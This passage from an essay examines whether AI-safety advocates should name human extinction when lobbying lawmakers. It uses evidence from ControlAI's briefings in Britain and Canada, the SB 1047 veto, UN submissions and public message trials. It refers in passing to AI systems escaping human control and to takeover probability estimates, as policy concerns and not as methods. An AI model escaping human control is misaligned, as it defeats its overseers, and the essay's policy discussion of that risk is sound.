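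Serving politicians were more careful. When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would endorse it publicly. The people who did endorse it had read, or at least received, a book-length argument, and few legislators will read one before a half-hour meeting. Nobody sent the same people a milder book, so we can't compare their responses to the two.

A former PauseAI employee offered some evidence that campaigning on issues other than extinction can fail too. The employee had expected people who joined over other issues to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000, but gained no recruits from it. Its media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The employee now thinks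 PauseAI should put extinction at the center of everything it does.

That is one small group's experience with the public, and it conflicts with the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk was the weakest theme. But it does show that advocates who raise an issue people already care about won't necessarily attract those people, who may have other organizations to join, as artists angry about copyright do.

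### Laws that don't contain their own reason

Even if advocates win over a lawmaker by citing a substitute risk, the resulting law may not address the risk they fear most. Mikhail Samin gives an example in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. Suppose advocates persuade policymakers to pass laws against AI systems that help people make bioweapons or that users can jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules). OpenAI then spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, Anthropic removes dangerous biology from its training data, and both go on building more capable systems. Both companies have complied with the laws, but the laws do nothing to prevent a system from escaping human control.

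To amend the law, according to Samin, the advocates must get a second hearing after the policymakers have moved on, and convince them of a completely different danger. They also have to explain why they never mentioned their main worry. And they must win over everyone else whose agreement the amendment needs, including people who supported the original law because they expected to enjoy AI's economic benefits once the companies had fixed the jailbreaks. The companies will oppose the amendment because they have already paid for those fixes.

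In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie calls a recommendation "brittle" if officials adopt it without understanding its rationale. When it becomes inconvenient or circumstances change, nobody in the institution can defend it, because nobody knows what it was for. He would therefore rather explain the risks to policymakers than hand them a list of measures.

Samin's argument is strongest for rules that name a particular hazard and much weaker for general powers, such as a duty to report incidents or an agency that can inspect models before release. An inspector hired to look for bioweapons knowledge can later look for deception as well. One commenter argued that legislators learn to write better rules by experimenting with early, simple ones. Another thought that even flawed regulation would establish that AI is an unsafe industry in need of oversight.

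An American commenter on Segerie's post questioned whether legislators need to believe in the specific danger. The commenter had never heard of anyone persuading a political operator that a superintelligence might escape control, but had persuaded someone that terrorists could use AI to make a deadly virus. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that the specialists who draft the bill would probably cover loss of control anyway. If specialists could be relied on to do that, it would answer Samin. But legislators negotiating a bill are likely to drop provisions whose purpose they don't understand, which is the weakness Segerie describes.

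Samin has moved some way toward his critics. After talking to people who work in policy, he wrote that it might be fine for advocates to use other risks to gain access to policymakers, and then to talk about existential risk as well. Under that approach, advocates would still raise extinction, only later. He had also learned that many policymakers respond better to an advocate who brings a draft bill. In a later note, he said that he had changed his mind further and that the post no longer fully represented his views.

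### What organizations tell the United Nations

Segerie also thinks that advocates who stay quiet to please an audience end up censoring themselves everywhere. He reports that among the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with him, almost all obscure it in public. His own organization, CeSIA, removed the page about risks from its website after someone argued that the site would look more institutional without it. Segerie now considers the removal an error. A commenter imagined an official whom blunter campaign groups have worried, who looks at CeSIA's website, finds nothing about extinction and decides that the campaigners must be crazy. Segerie replied that the site accounts for very little of CeSIA's influence.

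He gives a more striking example involving about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" that AI must not cross. They drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that repeatedly mentioned unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. The drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA spent two weeks asking them to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

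To see how widely these risks go unmentioned, Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, or about 34%. Only 32 mentioned biorisk, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", and one mentioned "takeover".

A search for exact words misses people who describe the same danger differently. A commenter had an AI model read every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. Segerie replied that loss of control is different from existential risk. With the help of another model, he reviewed 64 submissions that his team's software had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. He added the 7% figure to his post.

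The corrected counts show that officials who read the submissions would seldom have seen extinction mentioned, and would have seen loss of control mentioned in about one of every 14. The counts don't confirm Segerie's suggestion that the other organizations were censoring themselves, because most of them may never have feared extinction. Testing that would require asking each organization's staff what worries them most and comparing their answers with what they submitted. The joint letter is better evidence of self-censorship, since Segerie knew what its drafters believed.

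*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (David Manheim, 2026) describes how such habits persist. The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support in public without seeming extreme. People who wait for it to move can always say that the time isn't right yet, and no event can prove them wrong. Newcomers learn the hedged version of the argument, and people make the original one only in private. Manheim thinks this happened to effective altruists, who spent years softening their public statements about AI. He thinks this left them less ready to make their case directly when the technology shifted the debate and the public suddenly became interested. He admits that most of their work to build credibility in those years seems to have helped.

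### The dispute over SB 1047

Both sides cite California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to be able to switch off the models they controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Its stated concern was "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

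Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit that AI threatens human extinction and that preventing this would take strong, enforceable regulation. They didn't follow the advice. After the veto, one of the drafters, a friend of his, told him the outcome had proved his advice completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a more watered-down version might have become law.

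Soares drew the opposite lesson, that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry because nobody had told them clearly that it was about human survival. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who had warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who had said it would entrench the existing technology companies.

The drafter thought the bill had alarmed too many people and Soares thought it had alarmed too few, and either theory could explain the veto. To tell which was right, one would need to know what would have happened to a blunter or milder bill, and California voted on neither. They also disagreed about different features of the bill. Watering it down would have changed its requirements, whereas naming extinction would have changed its stated rationale, and a single bill could have had light requirements and a preamble that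 named extinction.

The quotations from Cruz and Vance don't help much. They concern regulation in general, neither man had a vote in the California legislature, and opponents of regulation would probably talk about China and incumbents whatever a bill's stated rationale.

Newsom's reasons are only a little more useful. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". Taken literally, he was objecting that the bill protected people too little, which supports Soares's view slightly better. But OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley had lobbied against the bill, and a governor has good reason to give a respectable explanation for siding with them. Newsom also credited the bill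 with having "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, which fits poorly with Soares's view that it discouraged people from talking about the real danger.

A critic asked Soares whom a stronger bill would have won over, since the companies and investors who lobbied against this one surely wouldn't have been persuaded. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had told the drafters that naming extinction would make the bill less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend mostly agree about the bill's chances but disagree about whether a defeated bill that named extinction would have left the next set of lawmakers better prepared. The veto of a bill that didn't name extinction is no evidence on that point.

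### Reasons to wait

The drafter later partly conceded the point, saying that the endorsements coming in for the book were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington could say. But the drafter still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because bluntness that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

Someone who had worked on an AI report written mostly in 2023 said that resistance behind the scenes to the word "extinction", and even to "AGI", was so strong that pushing harder would have been counterproductive, but that by 2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously. Soares answers that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, which was part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. Both could be right, since people may tolerate a word in a private meeting that they won't accept in a published report.

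Segerie makes the best case for advocates holding back the risk they fear most, though he is also among those who most regret their silence about it. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he compares two ways of approaching an official. An advocate with a "bazooka" delivers urgent talking points whatever the official wants to discuss. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and makes an introduction. Months later, when the official has a question closer to the advocate's real concern, they call the advocate because they trust them.

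He prefers the second approach partly because so few people in a ministry matter for AI policy, perhaps three or four. They all know one another, so one bad meeting can end an advocate's access to the whole ministry. A parliament has hundreds of members, so an advocate who puts one off can try another. CeSIA already gets some meetings that purely campaigning groups can't. Segerie's patient approach has produced small results, such as a question about whistleblower protection in the G7's reporting framework for AI companies. He also thinks that campaigners who demand a moratorium sometimes neglect easier measures that could pass.

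But he warns that an advocate who never gets round to explaining the risks becomes a sycophant. A commenter who works in the same French circles added that trusted advisers have an incentive not to bring up anything disturbing, and that nobody outside sees their work, so nobody corrects it. The commenter wanted insiders to explain what they think and why, so that officials would trust them for their reasoning.

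Manheim is skeptical of strategic silence but allows that careful sequencing can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of effects is short, an institution backs the effort and the advocate quickly learns whether it is failing. An advocate working with three or four officials in one ministry comes close to meeting these conditions, but a movement that hopes to prepare a whole country for the idea of extinction over several years does not. Delay is therefore much easier to justify in a particular relationship than in a public campaign, especially if the advocate has decided when it will end.

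### A break-even calculation

A hypothetical example makes it easier to see what the two sides would have to disagree about. Suppose an advocate can approach 100 lawmakers and either ask for a modest policy without mentioning extinction, or mention it and ask for a stronger policy.

| | Leaves extinction out | Names extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers who keep listening | 80 | 50 |
| Share of those listeners who are won over | 30% | 20% |
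| Supporters gained | 24 | 10 |
| Lawmakers who stop listening | 20 | 50 |

Leaving extinction out wins 2.4 times as many supporters, but for a more modest policy. Naming extinction is the better choice only if a lawmaker's support for the stronger policy is worth more than 2.4 times as much as support for the modest one.

Lawmakers who stop listening also won't support later requests. Suppose each of them would otherwise have had a 30% chance of supporting one further modest request, so that losing each one subtracts 0.3 units. The cautious approach is then worth 24 − (20 × 0.3) = 18, and the blunt one is worth 10V − (50 × 0.3) = 10V − 15. The blunt approach is now better only if V exceeds 3.3.

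Soares and Samin would object that this leaves out the harm of being discovered. If half of the cautious advocate's 80 listeners later learn that the advocate hid the real fear, and stop listening for that reason, the loss of those 40 subtracts 12 units and leaves the cautious approach worth only 6. V then needs to be just over 2.1. With these numbers, the threshold is lower than it was before either loss was counted. Journalists and opponents have examined the field's donors closely, so discovery is not a remote possibility.

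An advocate could also open with a familiar risk and raise extinction before the meeting ends, which is close to Samin's revised advice. If that kept 70 lawmakers listening and persuaded 20% of them, it would gain 14 supporters. The stronger policy would then have to be worth only about 1.7 times as much as the weaker one, ignoring later downsides.

Whether a real policy clears such a threshold depends on estimates that vary enormously. Segerie cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is and about 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. On his estimates, the agreement would remove about 26 percentage points of risk. At the simple threshold of 2.4, naming extinction would be the better choice unless the modest policy removed at least about 11 points, which is a lot to expect from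 incident reporting.

That comparison assumes that a supporter raises both policies' chances of becoming law equally. If the modest policy were five times as likely to pass with the same support, it would need to remove only about 2 points to come out ahead. Someone like Soares, who thinks modest policies do almost nothing to prevent extinction, would still name the danger. But an advocate who fully shares his fear could still choose to start with reporting rules, if they think that a treaty has almost no chance and that the rules would catch at least some dangerous systems.

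## What happened when lawmakers were told plainly about extinction

In meetings with lawmakers, ControlAI's staff named extinction and then asked for public support. People had told the group at the outset to expect none. One in three British lawmakers gave their support in the first round of briefings, and ControlAI now puts its success rate at about one in two. Both rates are higher than the one in five assumed for the blunt advocate in the earlier example.

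### Seventy briefings in Britain

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs and about as many were members of the House of Lords. The rest sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. She also held eight meetings with staff only.

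She first looked for politicians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began contacting others out of the blue and following up until they answered. Many valued a 45-minute briefing because nobody in their office had time to study the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several people told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

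She then asked them to sign a statement. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to an activist community that some ControlAI staff founded, reproduce it in a 2026 assessment of the campaign. The signatories say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialized AI for its benefits to science and medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

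So signatories vouch for what experts have said about extinction, but in their own name they warn of a danger to security. They also ask for something the government had already promised. Such a statement is easier to sign than a declaration that AI may kill everyone. Still, these lawmakers put their names under a text containing the word "extinction", which the skeptics had said no lawmaker would do.

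The one-in-three figure covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet. García Martínez says only that more agreed than she had expected, so we can't tell how many stayed away because of the subject. Those who came may have been unusually curious or worried.

Politeness is a smaller problem, because ControlAI discounts polite praise and looks for commitments such as a signature. Some politicians may still sign to please two friendly visitors. García Martínez recognizes this danger, and points out that politicians can't answer questions about the campaign just by saying it was "a compelling pitch from nice people". She therefore tries to leave them with arguments they can repeat, such as that engineers grow AI systems rather than build them, and so don't really understand how they work.

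### Letting other people say it

Her comparison of two ways to raise extinction is the part of her account most useful for assessing the oddness claim. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the lawmaker will probably ask how, and she then has to prove it. She thinks that, as an advisor at a campaign group, she lacks the authority to do that convincingly. So she quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement instead and hands over the list of signatories, explaining who Hinton and Bengio are and pointing out the heads of the big AI companies. Lawmakers read down the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

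Some lawmakers are surprised or uncomfortable that the people building the technology signed such a statement. García Martínez tells them she felt the same, and that it made her ask what was driving the concern. By then they want an explanation, and she can give one without seeming to have raised something bizarre.

In Hollander's terms, García Martínez is borrowing the signatories' credit. Her results are therefore good evidence that lawmakers will tolerate the word "extinction" when it comes with respected names. They are much weaker evidence about how lawmakers would respond to advocates who assert the danger on their own authority, which García Martínez expects to go badly. The cautious camp is right that credibility matters a great deal, but that doesn't mean an advocate without much credibility has to avoid the subject.

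British advocates could also quote a minister. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The government had therefore already expressed a similar view in public when lawmakers heard from ControlAI a few weeks later.

When advocates quote company heads, some lawmakers suspect the executives of exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google so that he could speak about the risks, and that some former employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak about them too.

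Most of the other objections she describes are about AI itself or whether anyone can control it. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others thought that a country unable to remove suicide videos from the internet had no hope of managing superintelligence. Some assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. Advocates can answer all of these objections, none of which is a judgment about their character.

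Lawmakers sometimes find the idea of extinction from AI absurd. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteers that draws on ControlAI's lessons, lists "Sounds like science fiction" first among common objections. It advises volunteers to reply that the people building the technology are the ones giving the warning, and not to "lead with doom" or change their message for different audiences. So even blunt advocates think carefully about the order of their points.

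The guide also gives volunteers a false claim that could do damage. If a lawmaker says that experts disagree, it suggests replying that the experts disagree only about how large the risk is and how soon it might arrive, and that "even the floor is 10%". But Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun reject the danger altogether. A lawmaker who checked would learn that the claim was false and could use the error against the next advocate who called.

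### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI (2026) reported more than 110 British supporters by that January and a success rate of about one in two. By 5 May, according to lgonza, it had 125 supporters and had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. The exact success rate was 48.5% by lgonza's count, which excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before their meeting started.

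The rise from a third to a half could have several causes. García Martínez and her colleagues experimented with about a fifth of their pitch, so they probably got better at pitching. AI was also in the news more, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. The two rates may not cover quite the same cases either, so the difference doesn't support strong conclusions.

A rate of 48.5% over 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures if every meeting was with one new lawmaker. The other 47 or so supporters must have signed without a meeting or before one began, unless some meetings included several lawmakers. A lawmaker who signed after reading an email wasn't trying to please a visitor and evidently wasn't put off by the wording, though such signatures could also mean that signing takes little commitment.

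Lgonza and the co-author also compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months. It had a sympathetic press and an early signature from Boris Johnson. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, has gained about 45 parliamentarians a year.

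The paper concludes that ControlAI recruits more supporters per member of staff than almost any of the other groups, at about 31 a year for each of its three British advisors. But by the paper's own figures, Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament and recruited between 22 and 45 supporters a year for each of them, a range that includes ControlAI's rate. The paper discloses that its authors have ties to ControlAI and that ControlAI could comment on the draft.

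Even so, a campaign that named extinction recruited about as fast as successful campaigns on familiar subjects. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the word "extinction" makes most politicians back away. It doesn't show that the word helped, because nobody ran a similar campaign about another AI risk, such as cyberattacks, which might have recruited faster.

Most of the signatories also had little power over AI law. Thirty-two of the 125 belonged to devolved legislatures. The other 93 were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs signed. Peers never face voters, so they risk less by looking a little odd.

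Some supporters did more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

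On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, under a procedure that lets a backbencher briefly make the case for a new law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. Such people have spent decades building a reputation for good judgment, and they were willing to be associated with a ban.

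The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The campaigners' lack of access to ministers explains this at least as well as their strangeness does. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had mainly persuaded people who could only ask the government for a law.

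By September there were reasons to sign besides the briefings. On the date of the letter to Burnham, Reuters published its story about American lawmakers and the Anthropic researchers' warning. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked Sobel's bill and a similar American one to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. The signatures from early 2025, though fewer, are therefore a better test of the briefings than the later ones.

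### A hearing in Ottawa

The best evidence not written by campaigners comes from Canada. On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. They run Conjecture, an AI safety company, and have close ties to ControlAI. The official transcript is the committee's *Evidence* (2025).

Alfour called extinction from superintelligent AI the most urgent challenge that AI raises. Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognize superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban, and stop anyone from building it in Canada. Like García Martínez, both cited the 2023 statement early on.

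None of the MPs ridiculed the witnesses in the first part of the hearing. Linda Lapointe found their comments "very disturbing" and Luc Thériault called the presentations "quite compelling". Abdelhaq Sari said he wouldn't necessarily call the comments alarming, but "very factual", and he agreed with the witnesses about the risk. Thériault said some people would dismiss it all as alarmist rhetoric, then argued against them, pointing to how fast computing power and the models were improving.

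Their doubts were about what Canada could do, as one would expect with an arms control proposal. Gabriel Hardy worried that other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed. Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Sari asked whether the witnesses meant to halt the development of these systems or their use, and was not optimistic about an international agreement.

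The MPs also asked for advice on other subjects. These requests are more directly relevant than their compliments to the claim that talking about extinction makes advocates seem odd. Barrett asked the two men how to protect Canadians from deepfakes and cyberattacks. Jacob Mantle asked whether the government's AI strategy had its priorities in the right order, and Leslie Church asked how to improve Canada's AI safety institute.

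This is suggestive at most. Each MP had five or six minutes to fill and only two witnesses to question, and may have asked for advice without giving it much weight. A committee that invites such witnesses also expects to hear about danger. Still, the MPs could have publicly treated the witnesses as cranks, but asked them for advice instead.

ControlAI says its work led to this series of hearings, which also featured David Krueger and the head of MIRI, among others. ControlAI probably deserves only part of the credit. According to *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, another group was the first in Canadian civil society to do this kind of work, and ControlAI joined it in Ottawa later. Bengio and Hinton, who both live in Canada, were also talking to the government.

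Krueger told Canadian MPs that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. That stigma was among AI researchers, who knew the argument and knew one another. Advocates from that field may have assumed that legislators would react as their colleagues had.

### The count in Canada and the United States

Samuel Buteau, a former safety researcher in Bengio's group, leads ControlAI's work in Canada. Writing under the pseudonym Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he says he has briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, each for at least half an hour. More than 40 publicly support a statement that ControlAI released in June 2026.

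That would be about 30%, close to the first British result, if he had briefed all 40 himself. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one MP, Martin Champoux, as signing "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party with around 20 members in the House. If the total counts each of them, about half of it comes from one party's decision. However, the Canadians agreed to a bolder demand than the British did, for an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI.

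| Place and period | Whom ControlAI reached | Public supporters | What they backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, to May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | About one in three | Targeted regulation of the most advanced AI |
| UK, to May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125, some of whom had no meeting | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Canada, to November 2026 | More than 135 lawmakers | More than 40 | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence |
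| US, since mid-2025 | More than 100 members of Congress and staff | No count given | (ControlAI asks for a global prohibition) |

The national results are not independent. Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, says the group started from nothing in Britain, while in Canada, Germany and the United States it could begin by citing the dozens of British lawmakers who already recognized the risk. He thinks this makes each new country slightly easier. It also means Canadian lawmakers never heard the claim as a lone eccentric's opinion. Their response fits the "common knowledge" theory behind the 2023 statement.

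The evidence from the United States is the most limited. By spring 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices, with slightly more than one full-time staff member doing this work. It reports these meetings and the more than 195,000 messages constituents have sent through its tools, but not how many legislators it has won over. Perhaps few have signed anything. Most of the meetings seem to have been with staff, who can't commit the legislators they work for, so a low number would be hard to interpret.

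Some people in the AI safety field distrust the group's claims to be candid. A critic on LessWrong accused its leaders of being deceptive and of "strategic conflation" in how they talk about existential risk. Miotti replied that they put extinction on their homepage, and that more than 130 lawmakers publicly support campaigns that explicitly mention it. The British statement supports him on this narrow point, since its first sentence is clearly about extinction.

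### The Center for AI Policy

An older American group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), was less successful. It lobbied Congress for strict regulation and drafted a model law, the Responsible AI Act. Its director believed that unless AI companies' incentives changed, one of them would probably release a superintelligence that permanently disempowered humanity and killed billions of people. The group closed in 2025 for lack of money.

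Most of AI safety's own institutional donors declined to fund CAIP's staff of ten. They may have thought that the group was making no progress in Congress, disliked its tactics or worried about their own reputations. The outcome may look like what the cautious camp would predict for an organization with such views, but none of these reasons would show how a congressional aide reacted when a CAIP lobbyist mentioned superintelligence.

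CAIP's ideas have survived its closure, at least among advocates. In November 2026, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) still listed the Responsible AI Act, along with ControlAI's draft bill and MIRI's treaty, as an ambitious proposal to have ready if a serious incident creates the political will for one.

The director also argued against disguise, for reasons more specific to Washington than Soares's. Some AI safety organizations present themselves as mainstream think tanks with broad interests, partly to avoid attacks from senators such as Ted Cruz. If politicians believe this, they have no particular reason to call such a group in an AI emergency, because Washington has thousands of policy experts with better connections. Otherwise, they have caught the group clumsily misrepresenting itself. This argument is persuasive about organizations that hide what they work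 on, but weaker against one that says openly that it works on AI safety and begins its meetings by discussing cyberattacks.

The director counted the equivalent of about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States in 2025 but fewer than 60 full-time advocates, excluding CAIP's own staff. Congress has 535 voting members and thousands of staff, so many offices may never have heard the advocates' case, which is what García Martínez found in Britain.

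### The nearest randomized evidence

None of the evidence so far in this section has a comparison group. The closest thing to a proper experiment on legislators is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or neither, and measured engagement, for instance by whether recipients clicked on links.

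Stories and expert information both drew more engagement than the plain message, and they worked about equally well. This is slightly encouraging for advocates with a dramatic message, because it suggests that legislators respond to more than facts and figures, even on a technical subject. But the experiment didn't compare messages that mentioned extinction with messages that left it out. Legislators may also click on a link out of amusement, and clicks don't measure whether they would trust the sender later.

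### An experiment that would settle it

The Schiffs did show that it is feasible to run an experiment on thousands of legislators. A better test of the oddness claim would combine their population with ControlAI's method. An advocacy group would randomly assign state legislators to one of these briefings:

- An advocate says on their own authority that AI could cause human extinction.
- The same advocate quotes the scientists and company heads who have said so.
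- The same advocate talks for just as long about cyberattacks and bioweapons, and never mentions extinction.

Every briefing would end with the same request, such as support for mandatory incident reports, so that any difference came from the message, not the policy. The group would assign legislators to briefings before inviting them, and each invitation would mention the topic. Refusals would then count as results, which would fix the biggest weakness in ControlAI's figures.

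The crucial measurement would come a month later, when every legislator would receive a short recommendation on an unrelated bill, half from the group they had already met and half from an organization they had never met. If the legislators who had heard about extinction followed the familiar group's advice less often than the others did, but followed the unfamiliar organization's advice equally often, then mentioning extinction would have damaged the group's credibility. To test for inoculation, a new team would present a stronger case a year later and compare how the three groups of legislators received it.

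The experiment could test labels in the same way. Before the briefing, a random half of the legislators would receive a note in which an opponent accurately describes the group's funders and calls its members doomers.

Such an experiment is possible but would take hundreds of meetings. Suppose half of the lawmakers who hear the milder briefing support the request. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% among those who hear about extinction, about 170 lawmakers would have to hear each message. Detecting a fall to 40% would take almost 390 per message. ControlAI says it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. If it had split them at random between two messages, it could have detected a gap of about 16 percentage points.

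Legislators talk to their colleagues, so it would be safer to assign whole states than individual legislators, but that would require a larger sample. A harder problem is that the groups with the most experience of naming extinction don't want to stop. García Martínez writes that advocates who believe in the danger aren't "doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact". Such a group could still randomize whether it raises extinction in the first or last five minutes of a meeting, and count how many lawmakers agree to meet again.

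## What experiments show about how the public responds to extinction messages

Researchers have tested extinction messages on members of the public rather than legislators. The messages did poorly at getting people to act. This result matters to politicians, but it does not show that the people delivering the messages seem odd.

### Why lawmakers would care

Lawmakers give the most attention to public opinion on salient issues, those that people rank high among their concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research suggesting that when salience is low, elites and institutions largely decide policy. In AI policy, that favors companies that can pay for lobbyists and super PACs. A study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions over two decades found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on government policy. But campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns have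 forced those issues onto the agenda by making the public care about them.

AI may be becoming an issue of this kind. *UK Compass*, a report that draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote.

### Choosing between messages

Existential risk was the weakest of six themes in the American survey that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. They tested 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Market researchers use this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people who rate items one at a time tend to give everything a high score.

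Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons had modest appeal. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every group.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure whether any of them would persuade people or get them to act. In the paper's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health score fell sharply because of a single message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real.

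Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media campaigns to raise public concern about AI, so they had a professional interest in which themes work.

### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a more demanding test in March 2026. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who say they worry about AI and the few who act. The group planned to give groups of people different texts, then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

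The researchers preregistered their plans for the resulting trial, which had 3,467 British participants and covered eleven harms. Each harm had roughly 300 readers if the groups were of equal size. The researchers combined measures of people's willingness to act into an index. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14.

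The index appears to be relative, with the best-performing harm set at 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of the people who read about it took action. Participants weren't generally hard to persuade to act, since more than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

Extinction messages came last in both studies, and the result is more credible because the studies used different methods in different countries. The results for jobs differed. Jobs were the strongest theme in the American test. In the British trial, job loss was the harm people mentioned first without prompting, but it did much less to make them act. Americans and Britons may simply respond differently. It is also easier to call a message compelling than to sign a petition, and people who think they must solve a problem themselves have little reason to sign one.

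Anger, concern for other people and a sense that the harm was close to home predicted willingness to act, while anxiety and fatalism did not. This may be part of the problem with extinction messages, which frighten people without giving them anyone in particular to be angry with. But the researchers randomized what people read, not what they felt, so the emotions may not have caused the willingness to act.

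In the trial, people who read about AI in warfare became more concerned about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. A professional policy advocate who discussed the trial online guessed that people need to see how a catastrophe would happen before they worry about it. If so, advocates might do better to explain the danger of extinction more concretely than to stop mentioning it.

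The rankings could also change with the news. During the trial there was a scandal over people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make fake nude images, and anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers. Both studies were done before the two Anthropic researchers' warning in September 2026, and nobody has published a repeat of either since.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the public doesn't respond to extinction messages. They took all three from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

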